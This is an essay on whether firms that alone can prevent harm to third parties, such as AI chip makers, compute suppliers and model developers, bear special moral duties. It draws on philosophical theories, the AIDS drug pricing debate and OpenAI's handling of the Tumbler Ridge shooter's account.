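# Special responsibilities of firms that control frontier AI chips, computing power and model access

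## Does being the only one who can help create a special duty?

A small number of companies control the chips, computing power and models behind the most capable artificial intelligence. Their decisions can harm or protect third parties, meaning people who are affected by a firm's product or decision but have no contract with the firm. For example, a hospital's patients are third parties when an AI model has found a flaw in the hospital's software. Occasionally, only one firm can protect such people. Does that give the firm a moral duty that other firms lack, and if so, how much must the firm do? Philosophers have mostly studied this question with individuals in mind, such as bystanders, parents and doctors.

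### The pond and the rope

If a child is drowning in a pond and the only adult nearby can wade in and save the child with no harm beyond a wet coat, almost nobody doubts that she must. If ten adults are there and all of them can wade in, the duty seems to fall on all ten, though the child needs only one of them. But if the pond is too deep and steep-sided for wading, and only one of the ten has a rope, everyone would look to him to help.

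Philosophers disagree about what changes when only one person can help. A general duty is owed to anyone, and the usual example is the duty to rescue at small cost. A special duty is owed by a particular agent to particular people because of a relation between them, such as a promise, a role or dependence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* illustrates the difference with two cases. In the first, you see a man slip poison into the drink of the stranger beside you at a bar. You must warn her, but this is a general duty, because anyone who sat there and saw it would have to do the same. In the second, you have promised to remind a friend that he has given up alcohol for Lent. You have a special duty to remind him, which a stranger with just as good a chance to speak up doesn't have, because the stranger made no promise.

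The encyclopedia's test is based on this contrast. A reason to help is not special to you if anyone else in your position, with your power to help, would have had the same reason. In the pond case, if the man hands his rope to the woman next to him, the duty to throw it passes to her. If the child's father hands over a rope, he still has reasons to care about the rescue that the woman never had. By this test, the man with the rope has only the general duty of rescue. His sole capacity, meaning that he alone can prevent a given harm at the time it must be prevented, determines who bears that duty and adds nothing to it. Others have built on the idea of allocation. In 1988 Robert Goodin gave an account of general duties that institutions assign to particular agents, and David Miller developed a theory in which capacity is one of several connections that determine who must act.

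The test is less decisive than it looks. The encyclopedia concedes that anyone who draws the line this way still has to explain why being in a certain causal position does not count as having a "status", as being a promiser does. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Special Obligations* argues that we can't explain this by calling rescue general because I owe it to anyone who needs help and whom I can help. Promises have the same form, since I must keep my word to anyone to whom I have made a promise, and any duty looks universal once the relation is written into its condition. *The Possibility of Special Duties* (1986), a paper in the Canadian Journal of Philosophy, traces special duties to an agent's identity, relationships or history, and adds that such a duty engages no one else. The rope-holder's duty engages no one else, but the two sides dispute whether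 carrying a rope is part of his history in the relevant sense.

The answer determines how demanding the duty is, and for a company the added demands of a special duty are the expensive ones. If being the only one who can help only determines who must carry out a general duty, the rope-holder's duty has the limits of a general duty. He need not risk his life, he is free once somebody arrives with a second rope, and nobody can blame him for having left the rope at home. If it creates a special duty, he may have to make a larger sacrifice, keep the rope in repair and stay within reach of the pond, and the child has a complaint against him in particular if he does not.

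Simon Keller, a philosopher who writes on what grown children owe their parents, takes a position in between. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that being uniquely placed to give someone an important good is itself a reason to give it, and that a special relationship makes the reason stronger. So a stranger with a rope has some reason to throw it, but a father with one has more. The encyclopedia raises the concern that this may reduce to consequentialism, the view that one should do whatever produces the most good. If what matters is the good that I can deliver, then the relationship no longer matters.

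### Goodin's vulnerability principle

Goodin gave a bolder answer in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), denying that the father and the rope-holder have duties of different kinds. *The Vulnerability Principle*, an essay on the blog Ethics of Global Responsibility, states his central claim, the vulnerability principle: the more another person's interests depend on your choices, the stronger your special responsibility to protect them. In this sense, a person is vulnerable to a particular agent with respect to a particular threat, and the agent may do the harm by acting or by failing to act. The blogger adds that the threat must be present. A child splashing helplessly in the lake is specially vulnerable, but a child strolling along the shore is not, although both could drown.

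Goodin starts from duties that everybody accepts and asks what makes them binding. Promises seem to be the hardest case for his account, because they appear to bind only when the promiser chose to make them, and courts almost never enforce a contract that someone signed under coercion. His answer, which the same blogger sets out in *Promises and Contracts*, is that a promise matters because the other person builds plans on it and so becomes vulnerable to betrayal. The promiser's choice creates that dependence, and the dependence makes it wrong to walk away. Goodin supports this with the law of reliance, under which someone who realises that another person is acting on an innocent mistake, such as one about who owns a piece of property, can have a duty to correct it without having promised anything.

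The professions fit more easily. A patient and a doctor have a contract of sorts, but *Professional Responsibilities* lists features that bargaining cannot explain. The terms are standard, and the parties can change little. A doctor may choose whom to treat, yet must respond in an emergency. A therapist who wants to stop treating a client must give notice and allow time to find someone else. Goodin's explanation is that the client needs something basic, lacks the knowledge to judge what she is getting, and cannot easily go elsewhere, while the professional can easily find other clients. The case is plainer still for parents and small children. An infant depends on its parents for everything and has made no agreement with them, and *Parental Responsibility* reports Goodin's view that the model of promises and contracts is implausible here.

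Goodin argues that if dependence creates the duty in all these cases, it should create one wherever it occurs, including between strangers. He takes the strength of a duty to be roughly proportional to how much someone depends on you, and on you alone. The duty falls on you in particular because of "your special ability to help", a phrase that *The Vulnerability Principle* quotes, and not because of the other person's need alone. When an airline passenger stops breathing, a nurse on board has a stronger duty to help than a passenger who never learned resuscitation.

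If a duty to help were simply proportional to how much the person in danger depends on each potential rescuer, ten people able to wade in would each have a tenth of a duty, and all ten could walk on having done little wrong. Dependence on a group must therefore count as dependence too, or a large enough crowd would reduce each person's duty to almost nothing.

Goodin also calls for reducing dependence that the stronger party can exploit, in a chapter titled "Invulnerability as an Alternative". A man with the only rope should throw it to someone who is drowning, but he should also want a lifebelt kept beside the water. This is uncomfortable advice for a company, because its business often relies on its customers' dependence.

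Goodin's answer to the question about the rope is that sole capacity does create a special duty, and a strong one. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes him as a reductionist, someone who thinks that all special duties are applications of a more general principle, in his case the duty to protect the vulnerable. On this view, the rope-holder's duty is as special as a father's, but only because a father's duty also derives from that principle and is less special than it seemed. Most philosophers who write on the subject now reject reductionism, largely because we seem to owe things to our friends as friends, whether or not they are vulnerable to us. That objection has force for friendship, but much less for a chip company and a stranger on another continent, who are not friends. It does suggest that a critic of Goodin can grant special duties to friends and still deny them to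 third parties, on the ground that mere dependence is not the right sort of relationship.

### Consent and fairness

Goodin's main opponents are voluntarists, who hold that an agent can acquire special duties only by taking them on. In 1994 the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who defends special duties, set out two objections that any defender has to answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy bases its discussion on them.

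In Scheffler's voluntarist objection, the person who would carry the burden can ask why he should have to sacrifice more for someone merely because he happens to stand in some relation to her. The encyclopedia gives the example of neighbours who start a reading group, declare everybody on the west side of town a member, and require members to attend. You owe them nothing, even if the group is worthwhile, you are well read, and they would gain from your company. The man at the pond, who brought his rope to tie up a boat, could likewise complain that the other nine have made him responsible for the rescue without his agreement.

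The voluntarist objection fails against a duty to throw the rope. Voluntarists require consent only for special duties, and virtually nobody thinks that all duties need it. If being the only person who can help just determines who must fulfil a general duty, the voluntarist has nothing to object to. The objection gains force when someone asks more of the person with the rope, such as coming back with it every Saturday.

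Goodin replies that consent does not explain even the duties that voluntarists accept. *Vulnerability vs. Voluntarism*, a blog post, quotes him as holding that responsibilities to the dependent "both precede and constrain any bargain" over rights and duties. A doctor may not contract out of basic care, which is odd if the duty came from the contract. Goodin also argues that promises are a poor model for special responsibilities, for two reasons. A promise gives the other party a right to demand performance, but many special responsibilities come with no such right. And people can give consent only to another moral agent, so consent cannot explain any special responsibility for an animal.

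In the case of firms, there is a further reply that does not rely on Goodin. Some voluntarists allow that a commitment can build up over a long series of chosen acts, none of which is a promise. A passer-by may have a rope by luck, but a company that leads its market has usually spent years and billions of dollars becoming the supplier others cannot do without, so it can hardly claim that the position was forced on it. This reply is only partly successful, because a firm can choose a position for its profits without agreeing to use it to protect strangers, and the history of that choice does not show how much protection the firm took on.

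Scheffler's distributive objection is that special duties direct help towards people already in a relationship, even when outsiders need it more. A firm's insiders are its customers, staff and investors. The British moral philosopher W. D. Ross offers the standard answer that a special duty adds to what one owes insiders without reducing what one owes everyone else. This works when there is enough help for everyone, but fails when help is scarce, because help given to insiders is then unavailable to others.

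Goodin's account suits this question better than most defenses of special duties, because he would extend them to outsiders. He objects that ordinary morality leaves strangers only what remains after family, friends and colleagues have had their share. If dependence determines how strong a claim is, a stranger who depends on a firm can have a stronger claim on it than a customer who does not.

Goodin does not fully escape the objection. Suppose only you can reach one swimmer with a rope, while you and nine other people can reach a second swimmer, who is in worse trouble. None of the nine is moving to help. The first swimmer has the stronger claim on you if dependence is a matter of who *could* help, because only you could. But if it is a matter of who *will* help, both swimmers depend on you alone, and the second needs you more. Goodin's principle must specify which kind of dependence counts,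 and so must any argument about companies. A firm that says "if we refuse, a competitor will step in" is predicting what others will do. This is an appeal to replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do the same thing if the firm refused.

### Who holds the ropes in frontier AI

The companies that matter most are frontier developers and compute suppliers. Frontier developers train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Compute suppliers design or make AI chips, or rent out computing power in data centres. Some companies, such as Google, do both.

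Nvidia dominates AI chip design. It held about 70% of the AI chip market, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)*, which expects that share to shrink as Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI invest in their own chips. The research group Epoch AI attributes over 60% of total AI computing power to Nvidia's chips and much of the rest to Google's and Amazon's.

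Manufacturing is even more concentrated. Most chip designers own no factories and pay a contract manufacturer to make their chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC had a record 72.5% of that business in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce figures reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9% and China's SMIC 5.4%, according to the Taiwanese reporter 蘇 (2026), in *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*. These shares cover all kinds of chips, including those in phones and televisions. Dependence on TSMC is probably greater for AI chips because, as Tom's Hardware notes, TSMC also makes almost all the rival designs that may weaken Nvidia. A buyer who switches to another designer may therefore still depend on TSMC.

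A few very large companies own most of the finished chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. In the wider market for cloud services, which includes ordinary storage and software hosting, Amazon had 26% in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to Synergy Research Group figures reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). If one of these companies turns a customer away, the customer can, in principle, try the others.

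OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers used in December 2025, measured in equivalents of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. OpenAI used about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The margins of error are wide; Google DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million. Epoch AI also finds that most AI computing power probably goes to users other than the frontier developers, so chip owners have other large customers.

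Market share is a poor guide to a developer's power over access. A developer that runs a model on servers it controls, and does not publish the files others would need to run it, decides alone who may use that model. It can open the model to everyone, limit it to selected users or close an account. How much this control matters to others depends on whether a rival offers something as good.

None of these percentages establishes sole capacity, which depends on the particular harm and when it occurs. Even with its 70% share, Nvidia cannot keep a determined buyer from ever getting AI chips. But a cloud provider with a far smaller share may be the only company that can immediately stop a program running on its machines.

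### Three ways in which the pond is too easy

Unlike the child in the pond, who is one person in plain view and within reach of a rope, the people who depend on AI companies are often numerous, out of sight and hard to reach. Each of these differences is a problem for the idea that a duty grows with dependence.

*Diffuse parties* are a large population in which each person bears a small share of a risk or harm. For example, an airport's night flights might take ten minutes of sleep from each of 200,000 residents. Only the airport can reschedule the flights, so the residents depend on it. But each resident loses little, so if duties are owed to individuals one at a time, the airport owes each of them very little. Together, the residents lose more than 33,000 hours of sleep a night. Goodin's principle alone does not settle whether small dependences add up to a large duty.

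*Unidentifiable parties* are people who will be harmed but whom nobody can name when the decision is made. Suppose a jam maker learns that one jar in a batch of 10,000 contains broken glass. Somebody will open it and face a serious injury, but the jam maker can't know whom to warn. The jam maker clearly has a duty, but it is hard to say to whom, and a special duty is by definition owed to particular people. *Vulnerability vs. Voluntarism* raises a related doubt, that vulnerability may explain why a class of people has a claim without explaining why the claim belongs to one member of the class, or why it falls on one possible helper. The same group can also be both diffuse and unidentifiable, since 10,000 households each carry a small risk before anyone opens a jar, but only one will suffer the injury.

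*Indirect dependants* are people whom a firm can protect only through an intermediary. For example, a lock maker might discover that a thin strip of metal opens one of its models, which it sold to landlords whose tenants may not change the locks. Only the lock maker knows of the flaw and can design the replacement part, but only the landlords can fit it. The tenants therefore depend on both, and neither has sole capacity in the strict sense. The lock maker should at least tell the landlords. If a landlord ignores the letter, the lock maker has to decide whether to press him, pay for the fitting, or warn the tenants directly, even though a warning to thousands of tenants will also reach burglars.

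## Drug companies and AIDS in Africa: the duty of a firm with a unique ability to rescue

Long before anyone asked the question about AI, business ethicists used the AIDS epidemic to debate what companies owe people whom only they can rescue. In 1996 scientists announced that three antiretroviral drugs, taken together, could treat HIV successfully. Merck, Glaxo Wellcome and a few other companies each owned one or more of these drugs and could make and ship drugs worldwide. A year's treatment cost about $10,000 in the United States, which hardly anyone in sub-Saharan Africa could pay. *The All-Stakeholders-Considered Case for Corporate Beneficence* (De los Reyes, 2022) quotes estimates that 28.5 million people in the region had HIV or AIDS in 2001. In 2004 the disease killed 2.4 million people there, while no more than a million received antiretroviral drugs. The rest were third parties to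 the companies because they were too poor to be customers.

### Could only the patent holders help?

Other companies knew how to make the drugs. Soares reports in *The HIV/AIDS crisis and corporate moral responsibility* that Uganda joined a scheme of negotiated discounts in May 2000 but gained most after October, when it began to import copies from Cipla, an Indian manufacturer. The price of Combivir, a GlaxoSmithKline pill that combines two of the drugs, fell from $220 in May 2000 to $71 in February 2001. The cheapest three-drug combination, an Indian copy, cost $40 a month. *A Dollar A Day*, a report on the wider market, gives more credit to activists. It finds that the price of a year's treatment fell from over $10,000 in 2000 to $140 in 2005, and that the first and largest drop, to about $1,000, came after they persuaded drug companies to offer charitable prices.

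The patent holders' position was therefore partly a legal one, since they could make the drugs and could also try to stop others from making them. The PLoS Medicine editorial *Drug Companies Should Be Held More Accountable for Their Human Rights Responsibilities* (2010) recounts how thirty-nine companies sued the South African government for trying to legalise imports of cheaper copies, then dropped the case after public protest. If the man at the pond has the only rope because he keeps sending away people who bring their own, his first duty is to stop sending them away. That duty doesn't depend on a theory of rescue, and it is less demanding than a duty to rescue.

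Not enforcing a patent isn't always enough, though. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Moderna said it would not use its patents to block copies of its vaccine, but it refused to share the know-how to make it. De los Reyes objects that other manufacturers then had to work it out for themselves while people died. Permission may be all that rivals need if they can already copy a drug, but otherwise the inventor has to help them.

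### Merck and river blindness

In 1987 Merck promised to donate Mectizan, its treatment for river blindness, a parasitic disease spread by black flies, in whatever quantity was needed for as long as it was needed. *Growth, Challenges, and Solutions over 25 Years of Mectizan* (Lawrence, Sodahlon and colleagues, 2015) gives an account from inside the programme that manages the donation. Many of the people at risk lived in remote areas with poor health services, and nobody had a way of reaching them. Merck asked United Nations and development agencies to distribute the drug, but none came forward. It then set up its own programme and a committee of experts to work out how to distribute it. When field workers complained that they had to split tablets and open foil strips for hundreds of people at a time, Merck halved the tablet size and switched to bottles of 500.

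By 2013 Merck had shipped enough tablets for 1.3 billion treatments, and the programme now reaches over 300 million people a year, according to *Implications of global health funding patterns*. Using Merck's own valuation of $1.50 a tablet, *The Contributions of Onchocerciasis Control and Elimination Programs* puts twenty years of donations at over two billion dollars. The tablets may have cost much less to make.

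The patients depended on Merck indirectly, and Merck created an intermediary when none existed. This weakens the excuse that a company cannot reach the people at risk. It doesn't prove that Merck had a duty, since a generous company would have done the same. Merck also gave up few sales, because most people who needed the drug could not have bought it. The owners of AIDS drugs had more to lose, because their customers in rich countries paid full price and might ask why Uganda paid so little.

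### Dunfee's argument

In *Do Firms with Unique Competencies for Rescuing Victims of Human Catastrophes Have Special Obligations?* (2006), the business ethicist Thomas Dunfee argues that they do. He first concedes that companies normally have "moral free space" to decide which social problems to work on and how much to spend. There will always be unmet needs that some company could help with, and Dunfee does not want each of them to create a duty, so he looks for a narrow exception.

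The exception applies only when there is a catastrophe and a firm has a unique competency to rescue the victims. Dunfee defines a catastrophe as hundreds of thousands of people currently suffering severe injury, deprivation or death. He argues that the firm must then devote substantial resources to its best efforts to help them. AIDS in sub-Saharan Africa was a catastrophe and the global drug companies had the competency, so they had this duty.

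Dunfee calls a firm's competency unique when no other firm has a greater one, so two equally capable firms both qualify. He compares a firm only with other firms, so a company is not excused because a government could do more. His definition has to be looser than sole capacity because several companies owned parts of the AIDS drug combination. Therefore, even if his argument succeeds, it is not evidence that being the *only* one who can help makes a moral difference.

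It is harder to explain why the duty binds anyone. Dunfee cites Goodin, who would say that the patients' dependence creates it. Dunfee himself appeals to a social contract between business and society, and to the firm's own record. He argues that a firm that has chosen to run social programmes "has voluntarily accepted a social role", at least up to the level of what it has already done. This is a clever answer to voluntarists, who think that special duties need consent. But De los Reyes counts the lack of a clear foundation as one of the argument's fundamental limitations, and he seems right, because a firm that sponsors an orchestra does not obviously consent to fighting an epidemic.

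### Past generosity as a measure

Dunfee's most unusual step was to say how much a firm owes. The minimum is the largest of four sums: what the firm spent on social initiatives in its latest year, its five-year average, the average for its industry, and the average for firms in its home country. A firm in serious financial trouble may give less. Any firm may also continue other social projects if the case for them is just as strong.

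The companies and figures in this example are invented. Alder, Birch and Cedar make up a whole industry and are equally able to help in an epidemic. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Company | Latest year | Five-year average | Industry average | National average | Minimum owed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 60 | 80 | 110 | 25 | 110 |
| Birch | 270 | 240 | 110 | 25 | 270 |
| Cedar | 0 | 0 | 110 | 25 | 110 |

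Cedar has never given anything, but the formula rightly says it still has to contribute, because the industry average sets a minimum. The problem is that Birch owes more than twice as much as Cedar only because it used to be more generous. A company that sees a catastrophe coming would therefore benefit from cutting its charity budget early, and if the whole industry cuts, the minimum falls for everyone. The five-year average slows this down but doesn't prevent it.

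Alder's minimum in the table is $110 million whether half a million people are dying or twenty million. As de los Reyes explains, Dunfee ties the sum to the firm's social budget and not to the urgency of the need, which helps Dunfee answer critics who would find the duty too radical. The number of patients helped also depends on the price of the drugs. Alder's $110 million pays for a year's treatment for 11,000 people at $10,000 each, or about 786,000 at $140. A company that could value its donations at the American list price could therefore meet its minimum by giving far fewer drugs.

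The allowance for financial trouble also has an awkward consequence. Dunfee gives the example of Merck, which faced large legal claims over its painkiller Vioxx and so might not be able to keep up its giving. Under this rule, the harm one product does to its users can reduce what the company owes to people who had nothing to do with that product, such as AIDS patients.

In Dunfee's defence, he was setting a minimum, and most of his colleagues offered no number. They relied on Kant's duty of beneficence, which requires people to care about the good of others but lets them choose when to act on it. One of them, Wim Dubbink, concluded that in any specific situation a firm that has considered helping is never wrong to put something else first, which means a dying patient can't rely on the duty. De los Reyes tries to improve on this by asking what a company can afford, considering all its stakeholders.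 He argues that managers who are committed to human well-being must act when refusing would betray that commitment, but he is addressing managers who already care.

A firm's past giving is decent evidence of what it can afford without harming its business, and outsiders can check it. But it is the wrong measure of a duty to rescue, which should depend on what the victims need and what helping would cost. The duty of a man with a rope to save someone drowning in a pond doesn't depend on how much he gave to charity last year. The formula would also require very little of a young company with no record of giving in an industry that gives little, no matter how much that company alone could do.

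### Hsieh's duty of rescue

Nien-hê Hsieh, then a professor of legal studies at the Wharton business school, made a simpler argument in a seminar that Knowledge at Wharton described. He borrowed a principle from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon: if you can prevent something very bad, or relieve someone's dire plight, by making a slight or even moderate sacrifice, it is wrong not to. Hsieh applies this general duty to companies unchanged, so it covers any company well placed to help, even if others could help too.

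Hsieh used the principle of rescue to justify three existing programmes. Pfizer was donating an antifungal drug for infections that strike people with HIV. Merck had committed $50 million and free antiviral drugs to a partnership with the Gates Foundation in Botswana. GlaxoSmithKline was helping people with HIV take part in policy discussions. The first two look like rescues. The third is worthwhile, but it is hard to see whom it rescued, and a principle that covers it will also cover much ordinary charity.

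Hsieh wanted a duty that a profit-making company could accept. He thought managers should rank claims instead of balancing them against one another, meeting the urgent claim first and then returning to business. He said this gives the duty a "built-in limit". That is true of rescuing one child from a pond, but HIV treatment has to continue, and three million people had caught the virus the year before he spoke. One member of his audience asked whether rescue is cumulative. With so many people infected, a company could spend indefinitely on the urgent claim. Only the requirement that the cost be moderate limits the duty, and Hsieh would need to say whether that means moderate each year or in total.

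Hsieh had a separate principle for people a company trades with. He argued that a party to an exchange who is far above a minimum level of well-being should help the others towards it. Ikea, for example, bought carpets from a region of India where many children had no basic schooling. This is closer to a special duty because it arises from a relationship, but it does not cover a patient who has never traded with the company.

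### Other people's money

Hsieh's audience mostly objected on behalf of shareholders. One participant said that firms "are not passers-by" and that the obligations belong to the owners, not the firm. Another asked why individuals shouldn't buy the drugs and give them away. Another example was a cab driver who sees someone in need but does not own the cab. The economist Milton Friedman had made the best-known version of this objection. He argued that managers work for shareholders, who generally want as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom, so a manager who spends the firm's money on social causes is spending theirs.

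The cab driver is a poor example for the objectors. If he passes someone bleeding by the road, he has to stop, just as the cab's owner would have had to, because hiring a driver does not remove the owner's duty. The business ethicist Santiago Mejia, whose work de los Reyes discusses, develops this point into a reply that Friedman could accept. Shareholders are people with duties to help others. When such a duty arises from the company's activities and shareholders would have to coordinate to fulfil it, the manager should fulfil it on their behalf. Private charity is no substitute, because a small shareholder who can donate money still cannot license a patent or reopen a production line.

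Wolitz (2019), in *A Corporate Duty to Rescue*, argues that managers and directors in the United States have the legal discretion to carry out a duty of rescue. According to a review in the law journal Jotwell, she thinks the business judgment rule, under which courts rarely second-guess managers' decisions, would probably protect them. She also thinks courts are unlikely to enforce such a duty.

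Mejia's reply limits how much managers can give away. If they are fulfilling the shareholders' duty, they can spend only what the shareholders would have been obliged to give up. That easily covers donating a drug with no paying market, but it would not justify giving away the product on which the whole company depends.

### What is special about a drug company?

The philosopher Pepe Lee Chang raised a more searching objection in *Who's in the Business of Saving Lives?* (2006). She argues that drug companies have no special obligation to save lives, though she does not deny that somebody should save them. If the duty comes from being able to save lives with little effort, then any profitable company has it, because money can save lives too. Yet people who demand free drugs from Merck ask nothing similar of Nike. Chang thinks a coherent moral theory must treat everyone in the same position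 alike, so we should either extend the duty to all such companies or drop it.

She considers the features that might set drug companies apart and finds each elsewhere. They make life-saving products, but so does McDonald's in a famine or Coca-Cola in a drought. They benefit from publicly funded research, but so do the computer and aerospace industries, and any debt would be to the public that paid for it. They could save lives by sharing patents without losing paying customers, but so could the owners of patents on vitamin-enriched rice. In 2002 they had the highest profit margins of any American industry, but another industry could overtake them. A firm could also meet a duty based on profit by giving to any good cause.

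Chang's examples refute the idea that an *industry* has a special duty by its nature, but they are a much weaker objection to a duty that depends on a firm's position. "Whoever has the only rope must throw it" applies to everyone alike. So does the duty to look after one's children, as Chang notes in a footnote, even though not everyone has children. And if Coca-Cola had the only drinkable water in a drought, few people would find it odd to single out the company.

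She argues that when only one company produces a life-saving drug, we should not hold that company alone responsible, because others, such as governments, could pay for the drug and distribute it. She adds that the philosopher Thomas Pogge adamantly disagreed. She is right that taxpayers could pay, and perhaps they should, but she is wrong about who has to act. Taxpayers can't buy pills that the only producer refuses to make or sell, so that producer has to supply them. Who should pay is a separate question, and the company can ask for its costs back without refusing to rescue anyone.

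Friedland (2015), in *Sustainability, Public Health, and the Corporate Duty to Assist*, argues that a company's duty to assist is proportional to how uniquely it is placed to help without undue risk to itself. This is Goodin's vulnerability principle with a limit on the risk a company must take. But Friedland then applies it to food companies and obesity, where no company is uniquely placed to help and the emergency lasts for decades. That case is less like a child drowning in a pond, so the comparison with rescue gives less support to a duty there.

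Another worry is that a duty to rescue could discourage the development of life-saving drugs. If only the inventors of these drugs have to give up their rights, investors will prefer other inventions. In an example from the Prindle Institute, people may sometimes take a baker's bread without paying, but nobody may take a luxury watch, which gives people a reason not to become bakers. The worry is serious for a rule that takes away the profits that pay for research. It is weaker where the beneficiaries could never have paid, and a company can often charge rich and poor countries different prices, as the British government proposed for essential drugs in 2002.

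Wolitz doubts that a company's duty should always be described as a duty to rescue. That duty falls on whoever can help now, whatever they did before, so the description can make a company that helped cause the problem look better than it should. She points to the industry's lobbying and efforts to restrict competition as possible causes of high prices. American tort law generally imposes no duty to rescue strangers, but it makes exceptions for people who contributed to the danger or have a special relationship with the victim, and *Global Pharmaceutical Markets* argues that both exceptions fit drug companies surprisingly well. Chang replies that the companies did not make anyone poor or sick. They did not cause the virus or poverty, but they are responsible for any lawsuit they brought to keep out cheaper drugs. A company that blocked the alternatives has a special duty because of what it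 did, even if many others could now help.

### Forceps, seat belts and AI

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, apply this debate to AI. Iason Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, so he is writing about what his own employer may owe. They begin with the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London who developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s. The forceps could save mothers and babies in difficult births, but the family kept them secret for more than three generations to protect their business. In 1723 the Flemish surgeon Jan Palfijn published a similar device he had invented independently, and within a decade doctors had made forceps part of standard practice.

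Volvo did the opposite with the three-point seat belt, which its engineer Nils Bohlin invented in 1959. After some internal discussion, the company let every other carmaker use the patent free of charge. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite estimates that the design has saved 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone.

Both inventors controlled something that strangers needed, and neither had caused the danger. Palfijn's forceps also show that people can depend on an inventor even if someone else would eventually invent the same thing. That took a century, and the women who died in the meantime depended on the Chamberlens.

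Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that everyone in the world has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. Of their five arguments, the one from human rights is closest to the AIDS case. They say that when a technology is the only way to secure a human right, such as a drug in an epidemic or a phone network after a disaster, the need is normally urgent enough to create a duty to provide it, and this duty overrides the owner's right to exclusive control. They would also apply this to cases where the technology is merely the best feasible option, which is a large step because it could cover many more technologies.

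They see three challenges to this argument. One is that it may not generalize, since a right to health may support a claim to a vaccine but not to every invention. They reply that people's basic entitlements grow as technology makes more possible, so the argument is strongest for technologies that affect most areas of life. They accept that it is weaker for narrow inventions.

Another question is who has to act, which also troubled Hsieh's audience. Human rights law first placed the duty on states. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that when states fail, responsibility passes to whoever has the capacity to help, which can include the companies that control a technology. On a rival view, everyone has the duty from the start but may choose how to fulfil it, and each party should do its fair share and sometimes make up for those who do nothing. Either way, this part of their argument uses capacity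 to allocate a general duty, so it doesn't need Goodin's claim that dependence creates a special one.

The last challenge is that this argument gives people no further claim to the technology once they have what their human rights require. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh concede the point and turn to other arguments for the rest, including one from beneficence, which holds that you should do something extraordinarily good if you can do it with little sacrifice. They prefer to measure that sacrifice against the benefit, which makes the principle much more demanding than Hsieh's. Spending $10 billion to bring the world $1 trillion in benefits would cost only 1% of the gain, but it could still bankrupt the company. They acknowledge that some philosophers reject this comparison and look at the absolute size of the sacrifice, and the choice between the two measures may decide whether a company has a duty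 to act.

They think AI probably does not yet meet the condition of necessity in most ordinary uses, because it is not yet important or widespread enough for human rights to depend on it, though they expect this could change. On their other grounds, they still think it "very likely" that everyone has a claim to benefit from AI, whether through free or cheap access, public services or a share of the profits. In their view, inventors may keep more of the benefits than others, but not all of them.

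Gabriel and Kasirzadeh distinguish this claim to benefit from a technology from a claim to have its risks controlled. They think the second claim is probably sound too, but they don't defend it. The AIDS patients had a claim to benefit, since they needed the drugs the companies made. A hospital patient who never uses an AI model may still need its developer to keep it away from people who would use it to attack the hospital. Her claim to have that risk controlled doesn't end when her basic needs are met. Where the danger comes from the developer's own product, her claim rests partly on the duty not to harm people, which doesn't depend on anyone's unique ability to help.

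The two claims can also conflict. Volvo could give its design to every carmaker without endangering anyone, but wide access to a model that is good at finding software flaws helps attackers as well as defenders. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that such technologies may need restrictions, and suggest that developers deliver the benefits through safer tools and services.

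## The Tumbler Ridge shooting: must a developer warn when the victims cannot be named?

Only a few companies owned the drugs that people with AIDS needed. Similarly, OpenAI, the developer of the chatbot ChatGPT, may have been the only organisation with information that the people of Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia, needed. On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before shooting herself. About two dozen other people were injured. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account over conversations about gun violence but had not told the police.

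Her victims were third parties to OpenAI, and they could not be identified in June 2025, since no report suggests that she had named a target by then. But the danger came from a single account, and people at OpenAI had read what she wrote there.

### From the ban to the courts

In June 2025 an automated system flagged the account, and OpenAI passed it to human reviewers to decide whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to refer her to the police. They banned her but did not refer her. In a February 2026 letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, OpenAI said it had made no referral because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning". The Wall Street Journal reported that staff had debated calling the police, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). After the ban, Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI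 says it discovered only after the shooting. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since written to the town that he is "deeply sorry" the company did not alert the police.

OpenAI and the plaintiffs disagree about who decided not to call the police, and why. Seven families sued in a California federal court on 29 April 2026 (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT Role In Canada School Shooting*), and people who had been at the school filed thirty more complaints on 2 September (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators saw a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). According to the September complaints, the team responsible for public relations, led by Chris Lehane, overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Lehane took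 no part in the decision and that public relations played no role in it.

British Columbia filed its own suit on 21 September. The province also alleges that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to call the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, reported that the attorney general complained that OpenAI would not give the province the shooter's conversations. No court has yet ruled on whether these allegations are true.

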